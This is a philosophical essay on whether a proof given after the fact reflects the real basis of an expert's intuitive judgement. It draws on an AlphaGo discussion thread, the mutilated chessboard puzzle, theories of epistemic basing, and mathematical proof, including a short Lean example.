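# Can a Logical Explanation Capture the Real Basis of an Expert's Intuitive Judgement?

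## What is being claimed?

An intuition is a judgement that someone makes without being aware of the steps leading to it. Experts often have intuitions. A mathematician sees that a statement must be true, or a chess player that an attack will fail, and only later finds the argument. Philosophers who study knowledge and psychologists who study expertise have both asked whether such an argument sets out what the judgement really rested on, or is new reasoning that happens to reach the same answer. People now ask the same question about computer programs, whose makers can record every step of a calculation and still not know why it came out as it did.

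A short version of the sceptical answer appears in *AlphaGo's farewell?*, a discussion that dhruva (2017) opened on the community weblog MetaFilter about the latest matches played by AlphaGo. DeepMind, an Alphabet company, wrote AlphaGo to play the board game Go, and the program had just beaten Ke Jie, then the world's best player, three times. It picks its moves using a search through possible continuations and neural networks, whose numerical weights come from training on games.

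On 28 May, a commenter named Nelson observed that people have long practice in understanding one another and have developed rigorous forms of thinking, such as predicate logic, that others can check. By contrast, nobody can argue with AlphaGo about its reason for a move. Joe in Australia replied the same afternoon with an example. While discussing a problem with some others, he felt sure he knew the answer and blurted it out, but the proof took him much longer. He writes that his intuition wasn't wrong, but it wasn't something he could convey.

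He thinks people use predicate logic mainly to communicate with others, and otherwise to communicate with their future selves. What they know at a given moment depends on too many internal states (emotions, intuitions, half-noticed observations) to store and recall easily, so they build a model proof. He thinks AlphaGo is in the same position. Even if it were taught to talk, it could not say why it reached a conclusion, and could at best give "a map of how that conclusion could be reached". He grants that someone could record and duplicate the state of the program that led to a move, but says that state makes sense only on the hardware. His last sentence makes the strongest claim, that an explanation people can comprehend "off the hardware" is "by definition not the one that was actually used".

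Two days later in the same thread, Kadin2048 made the milder claim that it is not particularly rare to feel you know an answer and then have to work painstakingly through a proof. Kadin2048 added that in music or art, people mostly accept that someone can tell which version is better without being able to explain how.

The comment by Joe in Australia makes several claims without distinguishing them. A specific problem with a proof helps to separate them. Joe never says what his problem was, so this section uses a well-known puzzle instead.

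### A chessboard with two corners missing

Cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off an eight-by-eight chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two squares that share an edge. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining board exactly?

The obvious approach is to lay dominoes along an edge, fill in the middle, and then lift a few and try again if some squares are left that no domino will fit. This might find a covering if one existed. But each failed attempt rules out only one arrangement, so proving that no covering exists this way would require checking every possible placement, and there are far too many to check by hand.

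The usual proof instead uses the colours of the squares, which alternate, so a domino always covers one black square and one white. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 of each. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no covering exists. This rules out every placement at once, without examining any of them individually. It also explains why people who try can't finish. Once they have placed 30 dominoes, the two remaining squares have the same colour, so they can't share an edge and the last domino can't cover both.

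The computer scientist John McCarthy used the puzzle as a test for theorem-proving programs. McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, calls the colouring proof creative in a technical sense, because it introduces an element, the colours, that is absent from the problem as posed. He considers the objection that a checkerboard already has colours, and replies that people initially treat them as irrelevant. Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, pose the puzzle on a plain array of little squares, so the objection does not arise.

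Shmuel Winograd of IBM found another proof, which doesn't use colours. Suppose a covering exists. The top row has seven squares, and dominoes lying flat within it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of upright dominoes, which straddle two rows, must extend into the second row. These cover an odd number of the second row's eight squares and leave an odd number, so an odd number of upright dominoes must also extend into the third row, and so on to the bottom. There are seven boundaries between rows, and the sum of seven odd numbers is odd, so the number of upright dominoes is odd. The same reasoning by columns shows that the number of flat dominoes is odd too. The total must therefore be even, but a covering needs 31 dominoes.

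### A short proof in predicate logic

Predicate logic is a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them, with fixed rules for deriving new statements from earlier ones. Small letters name objects. Black(a) means that the object a is black, and Covers(d, b) means that d covers b. The sign ∧ stands for "and", → for "if … then", ∀x for "for every x", and ∃x for "there is some x such that". A proof is a list of lines, each of which either is a premise, assumed without proof, or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules.

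The proof below establishes part of the colouring argument. It shows that a domino d with one end on a black square a and the other on the neighbouring square b covers a white square.

| Line | Formula | In words | Why it is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x∀y((Black(x) ∧ Next(x, y)) → White(y)) | Any square next to a black square is white | Premise: the colours alternate |
| 2 | Black(a) ∧ Next(a, b) | a is black, and b is next to it | Premise: where the domino lies |
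| 3 | Covers(d, b) | d covers b | Premise: where the domino lies |
| 4 | (Black(a) ∧ Next(a, b)) → White(b) | If a is black and b is next to it, b is white | From 1: what holds of every pair of squares holds of a and b |
| 5 | White(b) | b is white | From 2 and 4: given "if P then Q", and given P, Q follows |
| 6 | Covers(d, b) ∧ White(b) | d covers b, and b is white | From 3 and 5: "and" may join any two lines |
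| 7 | ∃x(Covers(d, x) ∧ White(x)) | d covers some white square | From 6: what holds of b holds of something |

With the colours swapped, the same seven lines cover a domino that has one end on a white square. Checking them requires no knowledge of chess or intuition about the answer, since each step either fits its rule or does not. McCarthy (1964) pointed out in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures* that the counting that completes the argument is harder to express in the language. A reader could check all seven lines without learning how anyone came to think of colours.

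### Process, grounds and basis

Suppose a chess player reads the puzzle, says "impossible" within seconds, and fifteen minutes later writes down the colouring argument. Several things about her are easy to confuse.

Her *process* is the sequence of mental states that caused her to say "impossible". AlphaGo's process is the sequence of computational states between receiving a position and returning a move. Two people, such as a chess player and a non-player, could write the same proof after going through different processes. In *When the solution is on the doorstep*, Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019) compared chess players with people who did not play chess. The players solved the chessboard puzzle more often but reported less of an "Aha!" when they did. On a coin puzzle, where knowing chess doesn't help, the two groups struggled to a similar degree and had the same degree of insight. The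 researchers attribute the difference between the puzzles to the chessboard puzzle requiring information about the colours of squares, which chess players already have. These results are evidence about solving rates and reported feelings, and any difference in process is inferred from them.

*Grounds* are considerations that would make a judgement reasonable, whether or not anyone relied on them. The colour count and Winograd's count of odd numbers are both grounds for the chess player's judgement of "impossible", even if the player has never heard of Winograd.

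The *basis* of a belief is narrower. It is the grounds on which a person actually holds the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes it as the reason "for which the belief is held", as opposed to good reasons that the person merely has. The two often differ. Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief* that people can have good reasons for a belief but hold it on the basis of bad ones. In an everyday example from the philosopher Dwayne Moore, Trent believes that he should ask questions in class. One reason for him to believe this is that Sonya will notice him, but he actually believes it because the professor is grading on participation.

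Moore also argues that a basis cannot be a brain process, because basing is a relation between mental states at the psychological level. Philosophers disagree about exactly what that relation is, but it is still useful to have separate words for what went on in the chess player's head before she spoke and for what her belief is based on.

An *account* is anything someone can tell another person about how or why a judge reached a judgement. A *reconstruction* is an account, given after the judgement, of how the conclusion could be reached. The chess player's written proof is a reconstruction. It may also be a *faithful account*, one that identifies what actually made the difference to her judgement, because she may have noticed in those few seconds that the missing corners match.

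Winograd's case shows that a proof can leave out how its author got the idea and be no worse for it. According to a personal communication that McCarthy cites, Winograd got his idea from a film about teaching mathematics by the Socratic method. A student in the film began to say that an odd number of dominoes project down from the top row, but the teacher interrupted and led him to the standard solution. Winograd wondered whether the student's idea would have worked. McCarthy also gives a one-sentence summary of a solution by Marvin Minsky of MIT. He writes that the summary looks close to the form in which Minsky discovered the solution, but that it is hard to tell.

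### Four claims in one comment

With these terms in place, the comment by Joe in Australia divides into four claims.

The *causal claim* is that the proof did not produce the judgement. His own story is an example, since he had the answer a good while before the proof. The *self-report claim* is that the judge cannot tell us what produced the judgement. He says this of AlphaGo, even supposing that somebody teaches it to communicate. The *expressibility claim* is that nobody can state in predicate logic what produced the judgement. He does not put it this directly, but it is a natural reading of his remark that the intuition was not the sort of thing he could convey, and of the contrast he draws between AlphaGo's real reason and a map in predicate logic. The *portability claim*, which concerns hardware, is that an explanation someone understands apart from the mind or machine cannot be the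 one that the mind or machine used.

He moves from his own late proof to the sentence about hardware in one paragraph, but each of these claims can be true when another is false.

Suppose the chess player said "impossible" because she remembered the answer from a magazine. Her later proof did not produce the judgement, so the causal claim is true of her. She can report that the judgement came from having read that no covering exists, so the self-report claim is false. That report can be written in predicate logic fairly easily, and a stranger can understand it without access to her brain, so the expressibility and portability claims are also false of her.

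Suppose a student works through the colouring argument line by line and draws the conclusion only at the end, so that the proof produces her judgement. Thirty years later she still knows the answer but has no idea how she reached it. The self-report claim is now true of her, although the causal claim is still false. Such forgetting is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tigers being native to Asia, which most people believe without recalling how they learned it. If the source was a line in a schoolbook, that line would be easy to write in predicate logic, so a cause that a person cannot report may still be simple to express.

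The reverse can also happen. A man answers the telephone, hears one word and knows it is his sister. If asked how he knew, he says he recognised her voice, and he is right. Yet no list of sentences about pitch and timing may capture what he responded to. If so, the expressibility claim is true of his judgement, although he has correctly reported, at least in outline, what produced it.

The example of AlphaGo shows that expressibility and portability are different. Suppose engineers recorded the program's state and wrote out every arithmetical step behind a move as a sentence of predicate logic. They would have stated the process in full, so the expressibility claim would be false. But if nobody could understand all those sentences, the portability claim might still be true. A pocket calculator cannot report how it multiplies 47 by 36, so the self-report claim is true of it. But if its designer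 programmed it with the long multiplication that children learn at school, the portability claim is false, because a child with a pencil understands the same procedure without the calculator.

Joe in Australia also defends the portability claim differently from the other claims. He says it is true "by definition", as a claim about what makes an explanation the one used, so even a complete record of AlphaGo's calculations would not count for or against it. Someone could test the other claims by looking at cases to see whether a proof came before or after a judgement, and whether the judge can report what produced the judgement.

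## Can a proof found afterwards be the basis of a belief?

The chess player said "impossible" fifteen minutes before she wrote down the colouring argument. If she noticed nothing about colours in those first seconds, the argument did not produce her judgement, and the causal claim is true in this case. But the belief left by a momentary judgement can last for years. If someone asks her that evening why she believes that no covering exists, she will give the proof. Whether that is the right answer depends on what it takes for a proof to become the basis of an existing belief.

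### Having good grounds and using them

In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and expect an A. Anna expects it because of her results, and Barry because he hopes it is true. Both have *propositional justification*, meaning they have grounds that would make the belief reasonable. Only Anna also has *doxastic justification*, because she bases her belief on those grounds.

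Barry is as likely to get his A as Anna, so it isn't obvious what he lacks. Patrick Bondy and Duncan Pritchard suggest that people like him are merely lucky to have evidence. Schönherr (2022), in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*, retells their example of Helen, whose trustworthy roommate has told her that there is ice cream in the freezer. Helen believes this, but only because she has an irrational fear of living in a world where her freezer contains none. She would have believed it just as firmly if the roommate had said nothing. An expert who blurts out an answer may be in a similar position, since she might have gone on believing it even if no proof had turned up. Unlike Helen's fear, though, the expert's first impressions may be reliable even without a proof.

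### The superstitious lawyer

The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised the best-known test case in 1971. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, all the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed the first seven of eight murders, and everyone believes he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer, however, has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he comes to believe that his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning which shows that the client is innocent of that murder, and recognises that it does.

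But the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found. The reasoning lacks the emotional force to overcome this wish, and only the cards can make him believe in his client's innocence. Without them, he would have gone on thinking the client guilty even after seeing the proof.

Lehrer thought that the reasoning could nevertheless give the lawyer knowledge. If it does, he must hold his belief on good grounds. Tarot cards are not good grounds, so the basis must be the reasoning. Since the reasoning neither produced the belief nor sustains it, a basis need not be a cause. This argument persuades only those who grant that the lawyer knows, and Alvin Goldman did not. When he clearly imagined the lawyer fixing his belief solely as a result of the cards, it seemed wrong to him to say that the lawyer knew, or even that his belief was justified.

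Like the chess player, the lawyer was convinced before he had a proof. Most experts, though, could probably keep their belief on the strength of the proof alone if the first impression faded. Lehrer stipulates that the lawyer could not.

### Four theories of basing

Most philosophers who write about basing accept some *causal theory*, on which a belief rests on a reason only if the reason causes it in an appropriate way. On such a theory, the lawyer's belief rests on the cards alone. The main argument for these theories is that a person's basis for a belief explains why she holds it, and that explaining a belief in this sense means naming its causes. John Turri, whom Schönherr quotes, offers a comparison from baseball. Curt Schilling pitches and his team wins. Pedro Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling had not played, but he sits in the clubhouse throughout and makes no difference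 to the victory.

The usual objection is that something can help cause a belief without being its basis. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, drops a cup of tea in surprise, scalds a leg, and believes that the leg hurts. Kevin McCain replies that only direct causes count as bases. This rules out seeing Sylvia as a basis, but it has an odd result for proofs, because someone who infers *q* from *p*, and then *r* from *q*, does not hold *r* on the basis of *p*. McCain answers that the belief in *r* still depends on *p*, even if it isn't based on *p*. Ye instead requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. This also rules out seeing Sylvia, since nobody thinks that seeing her is evidence that a leg hurts, and it avoids the problem with long proofs.

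Causal theories need not require the basis to come before the belief. Many require only that a reason sustain the belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a rope holding up a hanging plant. A gardener can tie a new rope to a plant that is already hanging, and later cut the old one. Likewise, a proof found afterwards could come to sustain a belief, even if the original reason is later lost.

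According to a *doxastic theory*, a reason is the basis of your belief if you believe it is a good reason for that belief. Lehrer's lawyer believes this of his reasoning, so it is the basis of his belief even though it has no effect on that belief. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, defend this verdict using a simpler case. A lawyer works for a cabal of brain scientists, who have arranged that evidence about her client's guilt or innocence cannot affect what she believes. She has good evidence that the client is innocent, reasons through it carefully and recognises it as good. Bondy and Carter argue that she has drawn an ordinary inference, and that causal theorists need to explain why the missing causal link should matter. They do not claim that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, since he could easily have drawn a different card.

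Doxastic theories seem to make a basis too easy to acquire. Ezekiel, another character in the encyclopedia, belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and he accepts this. It would be strange if his beliefs about the weather now rested on his belief in God. Keith Korcz replies that a belief about one's reasons counts only if it was caused by the reason and the belief it concerns, and Ezekiel's was caused by his leader's say-so. This reply handles the case, but only by making the basis depend on causes again. Doxastic theories also give great weight to a person's own opinion about her reasons, which is a difficulty because people in experiments have sincerely cited reasons that had no influence on them.

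Marshall Swain wanted to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer while keeping some link to causes. On his *counterfactual theory*, a reason is a basis for a belief if it causes the belief, or if it would have caused it had the actual causes been absent but the person still had both the belief and the reason. Suppose, then, that the lawyer never consulted the cards, but still has the proof and believes his client is innocent. He must also not wish to see the client guilty, because that wish would have prevented the belief. In that case nothing stops the proof from causing the belief, so Swain counts it as a basis.

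Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's theory with a case about a pendulum. A student measures its length and uses that to calculate its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She also knows how to calculate the length from the period. If she had held both beliefs without measuring the length, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore implies that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period, which is backwards. One possible reply is that the student would have to make a new inference, which the imagined situation should not include. Experts can also get the direction wrong in practice. Someone who is certain of an answer may accept a doubtful step in a proof because it leads to that answer. Their confidence in the step then comes from the answer, so the step gives the answer no independent support.

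In 2013, Ian Evans proposed a *dispositional theory*, on which a belief rests on a reason if and only if the person is disposed to revise the belief when she loses the reason. Other reasons can mask this disposition, so someone with ten sufficient reasons can lose one and keep her belief. By this test, the lawyer's belief does not seem to rest on the proof, because he would keep the belief if he lost only the proof and give it up if he lost only the cards.

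Schönherr builds on Evans's theory with a case much closer to the chess player's. The defendant's strange-looking moustache makes Judy, a juror, decide at first sight that he is guilty. She then follows the trial closely, and the evidence proves his guilt. Now the evidence would sustain her belief if the moustache disappeared, and she would be disposed to change her mind if the murder weapon turned out to be a toy. Schönherr argues that her belief is now doxastically justified even if the evidence is not yet causing it, just as a thermostat controls a room's temperature on a mild day when the heating never comes on.

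A critic might say that brains don't work like this, and that once Judy appreciates the evidence, it must begin to sustain her belief. Schönherr replies that this is an empirical question, citing models of perception in which the brain predicts what it will see and uses incoming signals only to correct errors. Evans was content for his theory to turn out to be a kind of causal theory.

### Before the proof, just after it, and years later

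One way to find the basis of a belief is to ask what would happen to the belief if a particular reason failed. In the chess player's case, the answer changes over time.

Before she has the proof, she would still say "impossible" even if a stranger in another room found a mistake in the colouring argument. The argument isn't her basis on any of the four theories, because she doesn't have it yet. She may have some other basis, such as a record of being right about similar puzzles. Or she may have none, like Sam in one of Bondy and Carter's examples, who wakes up feeling sure that it will rain. Either way, finding the proof later doesn't change what basis, if any, she had when she blurted out her answer at noon.

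Suppose someone refutes the proof just after she has found it. If she drops the answer, the proof had replaced the hunch as the basis of her belief. If she keeps it, the proof may still have been part of the basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre, which would stand on either the four corner legs or the centre leg alone. Removing the centre leg shows only that the others are strong enough. We also need to ask whether she would keep the answer if she learned that her hunches about such puzzles were worthless.

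The table below shows whether the proof is a basis of her belief at this point under each theory, assuming she thinks the proof is a good reason for the answer.

| Theory | She would drop the answer if the proof failed | Either the proof or the hunch would be enough to keep her believing | Only the hunch could keep her believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Basis | Basis, if the proof already helps to sustain the belief | Not a basis |
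| Doxastic | Basis | Basis | Basis |
| Counterfactual | Basis | Basis | Basis, if Swain's treatment of the lawyer carries over |
| Dispositional | Basis | Basis, though the hunch masks the disposition | Not a basis |

The theories disagree mainly about the last column, which covers the lawyer's situation. An expert who understands her own proof is more likely to fall under one of the other two columns, where the theories largely agree that a proof found afterwards can become a basis for her belief.

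Years later she has forgotten blurting anything out and remembers only the proof. If someone refuted the proof now, she would probably give up the answer, or at least stop being sure. The basis of her belief has changed, though she has held the belief throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example about the poet Pablo Neruda. Someone thinks that Neruda must have been a great poet, since he was a revolutionary and all great poets are revolutionaries. He later sees that this does not follow, but by then he believes that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature and that all its winners are great poets.

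Some causal theorists would say that the chess player's belief may still rest partly on the hunch she has forgotten. They allow a forgotten cause to remain a basis, because otherwise it is hard to explain how people are justified in believing things they learned long ago from sources they can't recall. On Korcz's theory, her belief cannot rest on the hunch, because nobody can hold a belief on the basis of a reason they no longer have. Mathematicians often forget a proof and remember only that they once checked it. If the chess player has done the same, a refutation would trouble her only if she realised that it applied to her proof.

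The causal claim is true throughout because it concerns what produced the judgement, but it does not settle what the belief is based on afterwards. The same written proof can accurately explain why she believes the answer today while only reconstructing how she could have reached it at noon.

### When the history is beside the point

Some philosophers would say that none of this matters to the proof. In *Begriffsschrift*, the 1879 booklet that introduced modern predicate logic, the German mathematician Gottlob Frege distinguishes how we gradually arrived at a proposition from how we can give it the most secure foundation. People may arrive at the same proposition in different ways, but its best foundation is more definite and depends on the proposition itself. Frege wanted to know whether the truths of arithmetic can be proved by logic alone or need support from experience. He argued that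 it makes no difference to this question if nobody could have thought of those truths without using their senses. In the same way, the film that gave Winograd his idea is irrelevant to his proof.

Frege invented his notation to make chains of inference free of gaps, so that nothing intuitive could enter unnoticed. He compared it to a microscope, which is better than the eye for fine detail but useless for everything else. Because the notation was designed to keep intuition out of proofs, a proof written in it may not be a good record of an expert's intuitive judgement.

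In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms *context of discovery* and *context of justification* for a similar distinction. He thought that actual thinking is vague and often skips steps a complete argument needs. He therefore held that the theory of knowledge should study "a logical substitute rather than real processes". He called this substitute a *rational reconstruction*, a term he borrowed from Rudolf Carnap. A mathematician's published proof is close to what he had in mind. He held that a mismatch with actual thinking is never a fair objection to such a reconstruction.

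Reichenbach also required a rational reconstruction to correspond to the thinking it replaces, so not every sound proof qualifies. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach’s Contexts*, points out that if a scientist's reasoning contained a logical error, the reconstruction has to keep the error. Judging the quality of the reasoning is a separate task. Replacing a muddled line of thought with a flawless proof therefore meets Frege's demand for a secure foundation, but it does not give a rational reconstruction in Reichenbach's sense.

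This makes a blurted answer a problem for Reichenbach. A reconstruction can supply the missing steps if the chess player had half an argument in mind, but if she had only a conviction, it has very little to correspond to. Reichenbach observed that when people see their thinking reconstructed, they feel that they only now understand what they think. That may be so, but a person could easily have the same feeling about reasoning that was new to her.

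The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* recounts that later philosophers used the distinction to leave discovery to psychology, and often described discovery as an intuitive leap that nobody could analyse. Others objected that discovery is an extended process in which people reason as they work out an idea. Aufrecht writes that after Thomas Kuhn's work on the history of science, some scholars rejected the distinction altogether because it set aside the circumstances in which scientists developed their theories. Paul Hoyningen-Huene has tried to save a "lean" version that only separates how someone came to accept a claim from whether the claim is justified. He believes that nobody has attacked this version. Aufrecht agrees that it can be useful but denies that it was Reichenbach's distinction, because Reichenbach's context of justification was largely a description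 of how scientists had reasoned.

The lean version is enough to show that the causal claim is no objection to a proof. A covering is impossible regardless of what caused the chess player's belief. But neither Frege nor Reichenbach gives any reason to think the causal claim is false, and what a belief rests on can matter even when a good proof is available. In an example of Turri's, a juror pays close attention and has excellent evidence of guilt, but ignores it and convicts because a coin came up heads. Her verdict is correct, and anyone could give a sound argument for it, but someone choosing a jury for the next trial would still want to know that she relied on a coin toss.

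### Rules of proof and changes of mind

Gilbert Harman, whose causal theory was the original target of Lehrer's example, also argued that rules of implication are not rules for changing one's mind, because implication is a relation between statements and inference is a change in what someone believes. In the seven-line proof about the domino, "b is white" follows from lines 2 and 4. But a person who accepts those lines and then sees on the board that b is black need not believe that it is white, and would do better to give up one of the premises. Similarly, an expert who is certain of an answer and finds a proof of the opposite will often look for a mistake in the proof, and may be right to do so.

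Harman's point supports a modest form of the causal claim, because even people who reason carefully and consciously need not change their minds by the same steps as a proof, or in the same order. But it does not show that the considerations in the proof had no influence. The chess player might have said "impossible" because she saw that the missing corners match, without going through anything like the proof's seven lines.

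Lewis Carroll raised a different difficulty in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but not its conclusion. In the domino proof, this would mean accepting lines 2 and 4 but not line 5. Achilles points out that if lines 2 and 4 are true, line 5 must be true. The tortoise agrees and has him write this down as a further premise, but still does not accept line 5. Achilles then says that if lines 2 and 4 and the new premise are all true, line 5 must be true, and the tortoise has him write that down too. The list of premises can grow for ever without the tortoise concluding that b is white.

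At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion instead of adding another premise that permits it. So Ye treats a person's acceptance of a rule as what enables her premises to lead to a belief, not as another premise. Similarly, pressing a mouse button moves a cursor only because engineers built the computer in a certain way, but their work is not another press of the button. Bondy and Carter consider whether Carroll's regress threatens their own theory, since someone could believe that her premises support a conclusion without seeing how they do. They accept this but reply that a person can draw an inference without drawing it skilfully.

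Carroll's regress shows that a list of premises always leaves out the step of drawing the conclusion. This is as true of a student who reaches the answer by working through the colouring argument as it is of someone who blurts it out, so the regress cannot show that an expert's proof played no part in her judgement. It also doesn't show that the rule is impossible to state, since the last column of the domino proof states it in full beside line 5, and the tortoise could read it and agree with it.

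## Do mathematicians know theorems through their proofs?

Mathematicians normally go on to prove a result, whatever first convinced them of it, and a few have described the moment they became convinced. In a lecture in Paris in 1908, Henri Poincaré recalled a discovery he had made nearly thirty years earlier. He had been working on a family of functions he called Fuchsian, then left on a geological excursion and stopped thinking about them. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain of this and carried on with a conversation, checking it only when he was back in Caen.

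Jacques Hadamard collected more such reports in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He himself once woke abruptly at a noise and found that he had the solution to a problem he had long been working on. He also asked mathematicians in America how they thought as they worked. Almost all said that they avoided words, and even algebraic signs, and thought in vague images. George Pólya was an exception, because a decisive idea often came to him with a well-chosen word.

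These recollections are weak evidence. Poincaré described events from decades earlier, and Hadamard could not check his colleagues' answers. People are less likely to recount hunches that turned out to be wrong, so such accounts probably exaggerate how often hunches are right. Poincaré himself warned that the feeling of certainty is sometimes misleading, and that a mathematician discovers this only when trying to write out the proof.

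Mathematicians' reports are more believable about when they became convinced than about why. A mathematician can easily remember that she was convinced on Tuesday and had a proof on Friday. But she can't be very confident that no reasoning led to her conviction, because she would have the same memory if she had reasoned without noticing. Poincaré says that the conclusion came to him, but not what made it look true. His story supports the claim that the proof he later worked out in Caen did not cause his certainty on the omnibus, but it doesn't show what that certainty was based on.

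### One theorem and three things called its proof

People use "proof" to mean how someone discovered a result, the argument they publish, or a fully formal derivation that a computer can check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a theorem short enough to show the difference. It states that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

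Suppose a student discovers this by trying numbers. She finds that p(−1) = 0, p(0) = 1, p(1) = 0 and p(2) = 3. She sketches a curve through these points, which comes down to touch the axis at 1 and then rises again. This convinces her, although four points cannot rule out a dip below the axis between them.

For publication, she would write that p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so their product is not negative. Mathematicians call this proof informal because it uses ordinary language and leaves small steps to the reader, such as multiplying out the brackets.

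For a formal derivation, she could use a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. In Lean, the proof assistant that most recent work uses, she might type:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have f : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [f]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
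```

The first two lines state the theorem. The third states the factorisation and calls a procedure named "ring" to confirm the algebra, and the fourth substitutes the factors into the goal. The last line cites two theorems from Lean's library (a product of non-negative numbers is non-negative, and squares are non-negative) and calls another procedure to show that x + 1 is non-negative. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean must still turn this text into the derivation, which takes the form of one long program known as a proof term. Lean's kernel, a small component that users have to trust, then checks this derivation. Lean's formal language is richer than the predicate logic of the domino proof, but the checking works on the same principle.

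A curve that touches the axis without crossing it suggests a squared factor, so the sketch may well have led the student to her factorisation. Neither the informal proof nor the Lean text mentions the sketch.

Bastounis and colleagues also give an incorrect proof of the theorem. It factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, but p(0) is 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who believed the theorem because of the wrong factorisation would be right and could point to a valid proof, but her belief would still be based on a mistake.

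### Does an informal proof stand for a formal one?

Published proofs are almost all informal, but mathematicians trust them. On what philosophers call the *standard view*, an informal proof is good because a formal derivation corresponds to it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, survey several versions of this view and argue against them. Jody Azzouni holds that an ordinary proof indicates a derivation, meaning that its role is to convince other mathematicians that one exists. Yacin Hamami holds that a proof is rigorous if and only if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. Jeremy Avigad holds that judging a proof correct is in effect judging that a derivation exists, even if the mathematician would not describe it that way.

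The standard view can explain why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct. According to Azzouni, they accept the proofs that successfully indicate a derivation. The view also does not require anyone to think in formal steps. Avigad writes that "whatever psychological processes the mathematician brings to bear" are reliable insofar as they track the correspondence between proofs and derivations. His position is therefore compatible with what Poincaré said about the omnibus.

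Yehuda Rav replied to such views in 1999 with a thought experiment about an oracle that can tell mathematicians whether any proposition is true. Rav thought this oracle would end mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs. He also objected that a formal derivation leaves out what the proof is about, since its steps are rule-based manipulations of symbols instead of reasoning about groups or surfaces. Avigad responds to arguments like the oracle one that proofs can justify theorems and still do everything else they are good for, and that the qualities mathematicians value in a proof can help them see that a derivation exists.

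Fenner Tanswell raised a different problem. An informal proof usually has many formalisations, often in different systems, so it is unclear which derivation the proof is supposed to indicate. Avigad sees this as an advantage, because if a proof that has one formalisation generally has many, it is easier to understand how an informal argument can reliably convince people that at least one exists.

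Weatherall and Wolfson think that the standard view gets the relation between logic and mathematics backwards. On their account, logicians designed formal systems as mathematical models of how mathematicians already reasoned, which is why the systems fit. They argue that treating formal correctness as the reason a proof is good is like saying that the Earth keeps to its orbit because our theory of gravity predicts that it will. If mathematicians came to accept a result that no known system could formalise, Weatherall and Wolfson expect that logicians would be excited and start building a new system, rather than tell the mathematicians that they were wrong.

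Weatherall and Wolfson concede that they have no example of an accepted proof that cannot be formalised in any system, and doubt that anyone could produce one. So they also argue from errors. Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 founded algebraic topology, but it was full of mistakes. He asserted that any three-dimensional space that resembles a sphere in a certain algebraic respect must be a sphere. The claim was false, but it led him to a counterexample and to the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians worked on for a century. Frege's attempt to derive arithmetic from logic contained a contradiction, which Bertrand Russell pointed out as his second volume was going to press. The contradiction also led to decades of important work.

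A defender of the standard view can answer that these errors were valuable but did not justify believing the false statements. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that an incorrect proof justifies nothing by itself, but they argue that justification comes from the whole process of looking for counterexamples, trying known techniques and connecting a result to others, and that errors contribute to this process.

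Mathematicians rarely have a formal derivation in front of them, whichever side is right about what makes proofs valuable. On any of the theories of basing, it is hard to see how someone's belief could be based on a derivation that nobody has written or thought through. Such a derivation might still explain why mathematicians' beliefs are so often true. The standard view is more plausible as an account of the grounds for a theorem than of the basis on which people believe it.

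### How mathematicians come to accept a proof

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston described what he and his colleagues relied on. He lists several ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as the slope of a tangent, as a speed, and as what the graph looks like under an ever stronger microscope. Translating them into formal definitions, he writes, begins to erase the differences between them. He observes that excellent mathematicians often don't know the standard formal usage of "for all" and "there exists", though they all carry out the reasoning that these phrases express. When he reads a paper in a familiar field, he concentrates on "the thoughts that are between the lines", and often feels that he could write out the formal part himself more easily than follow the paper's version.

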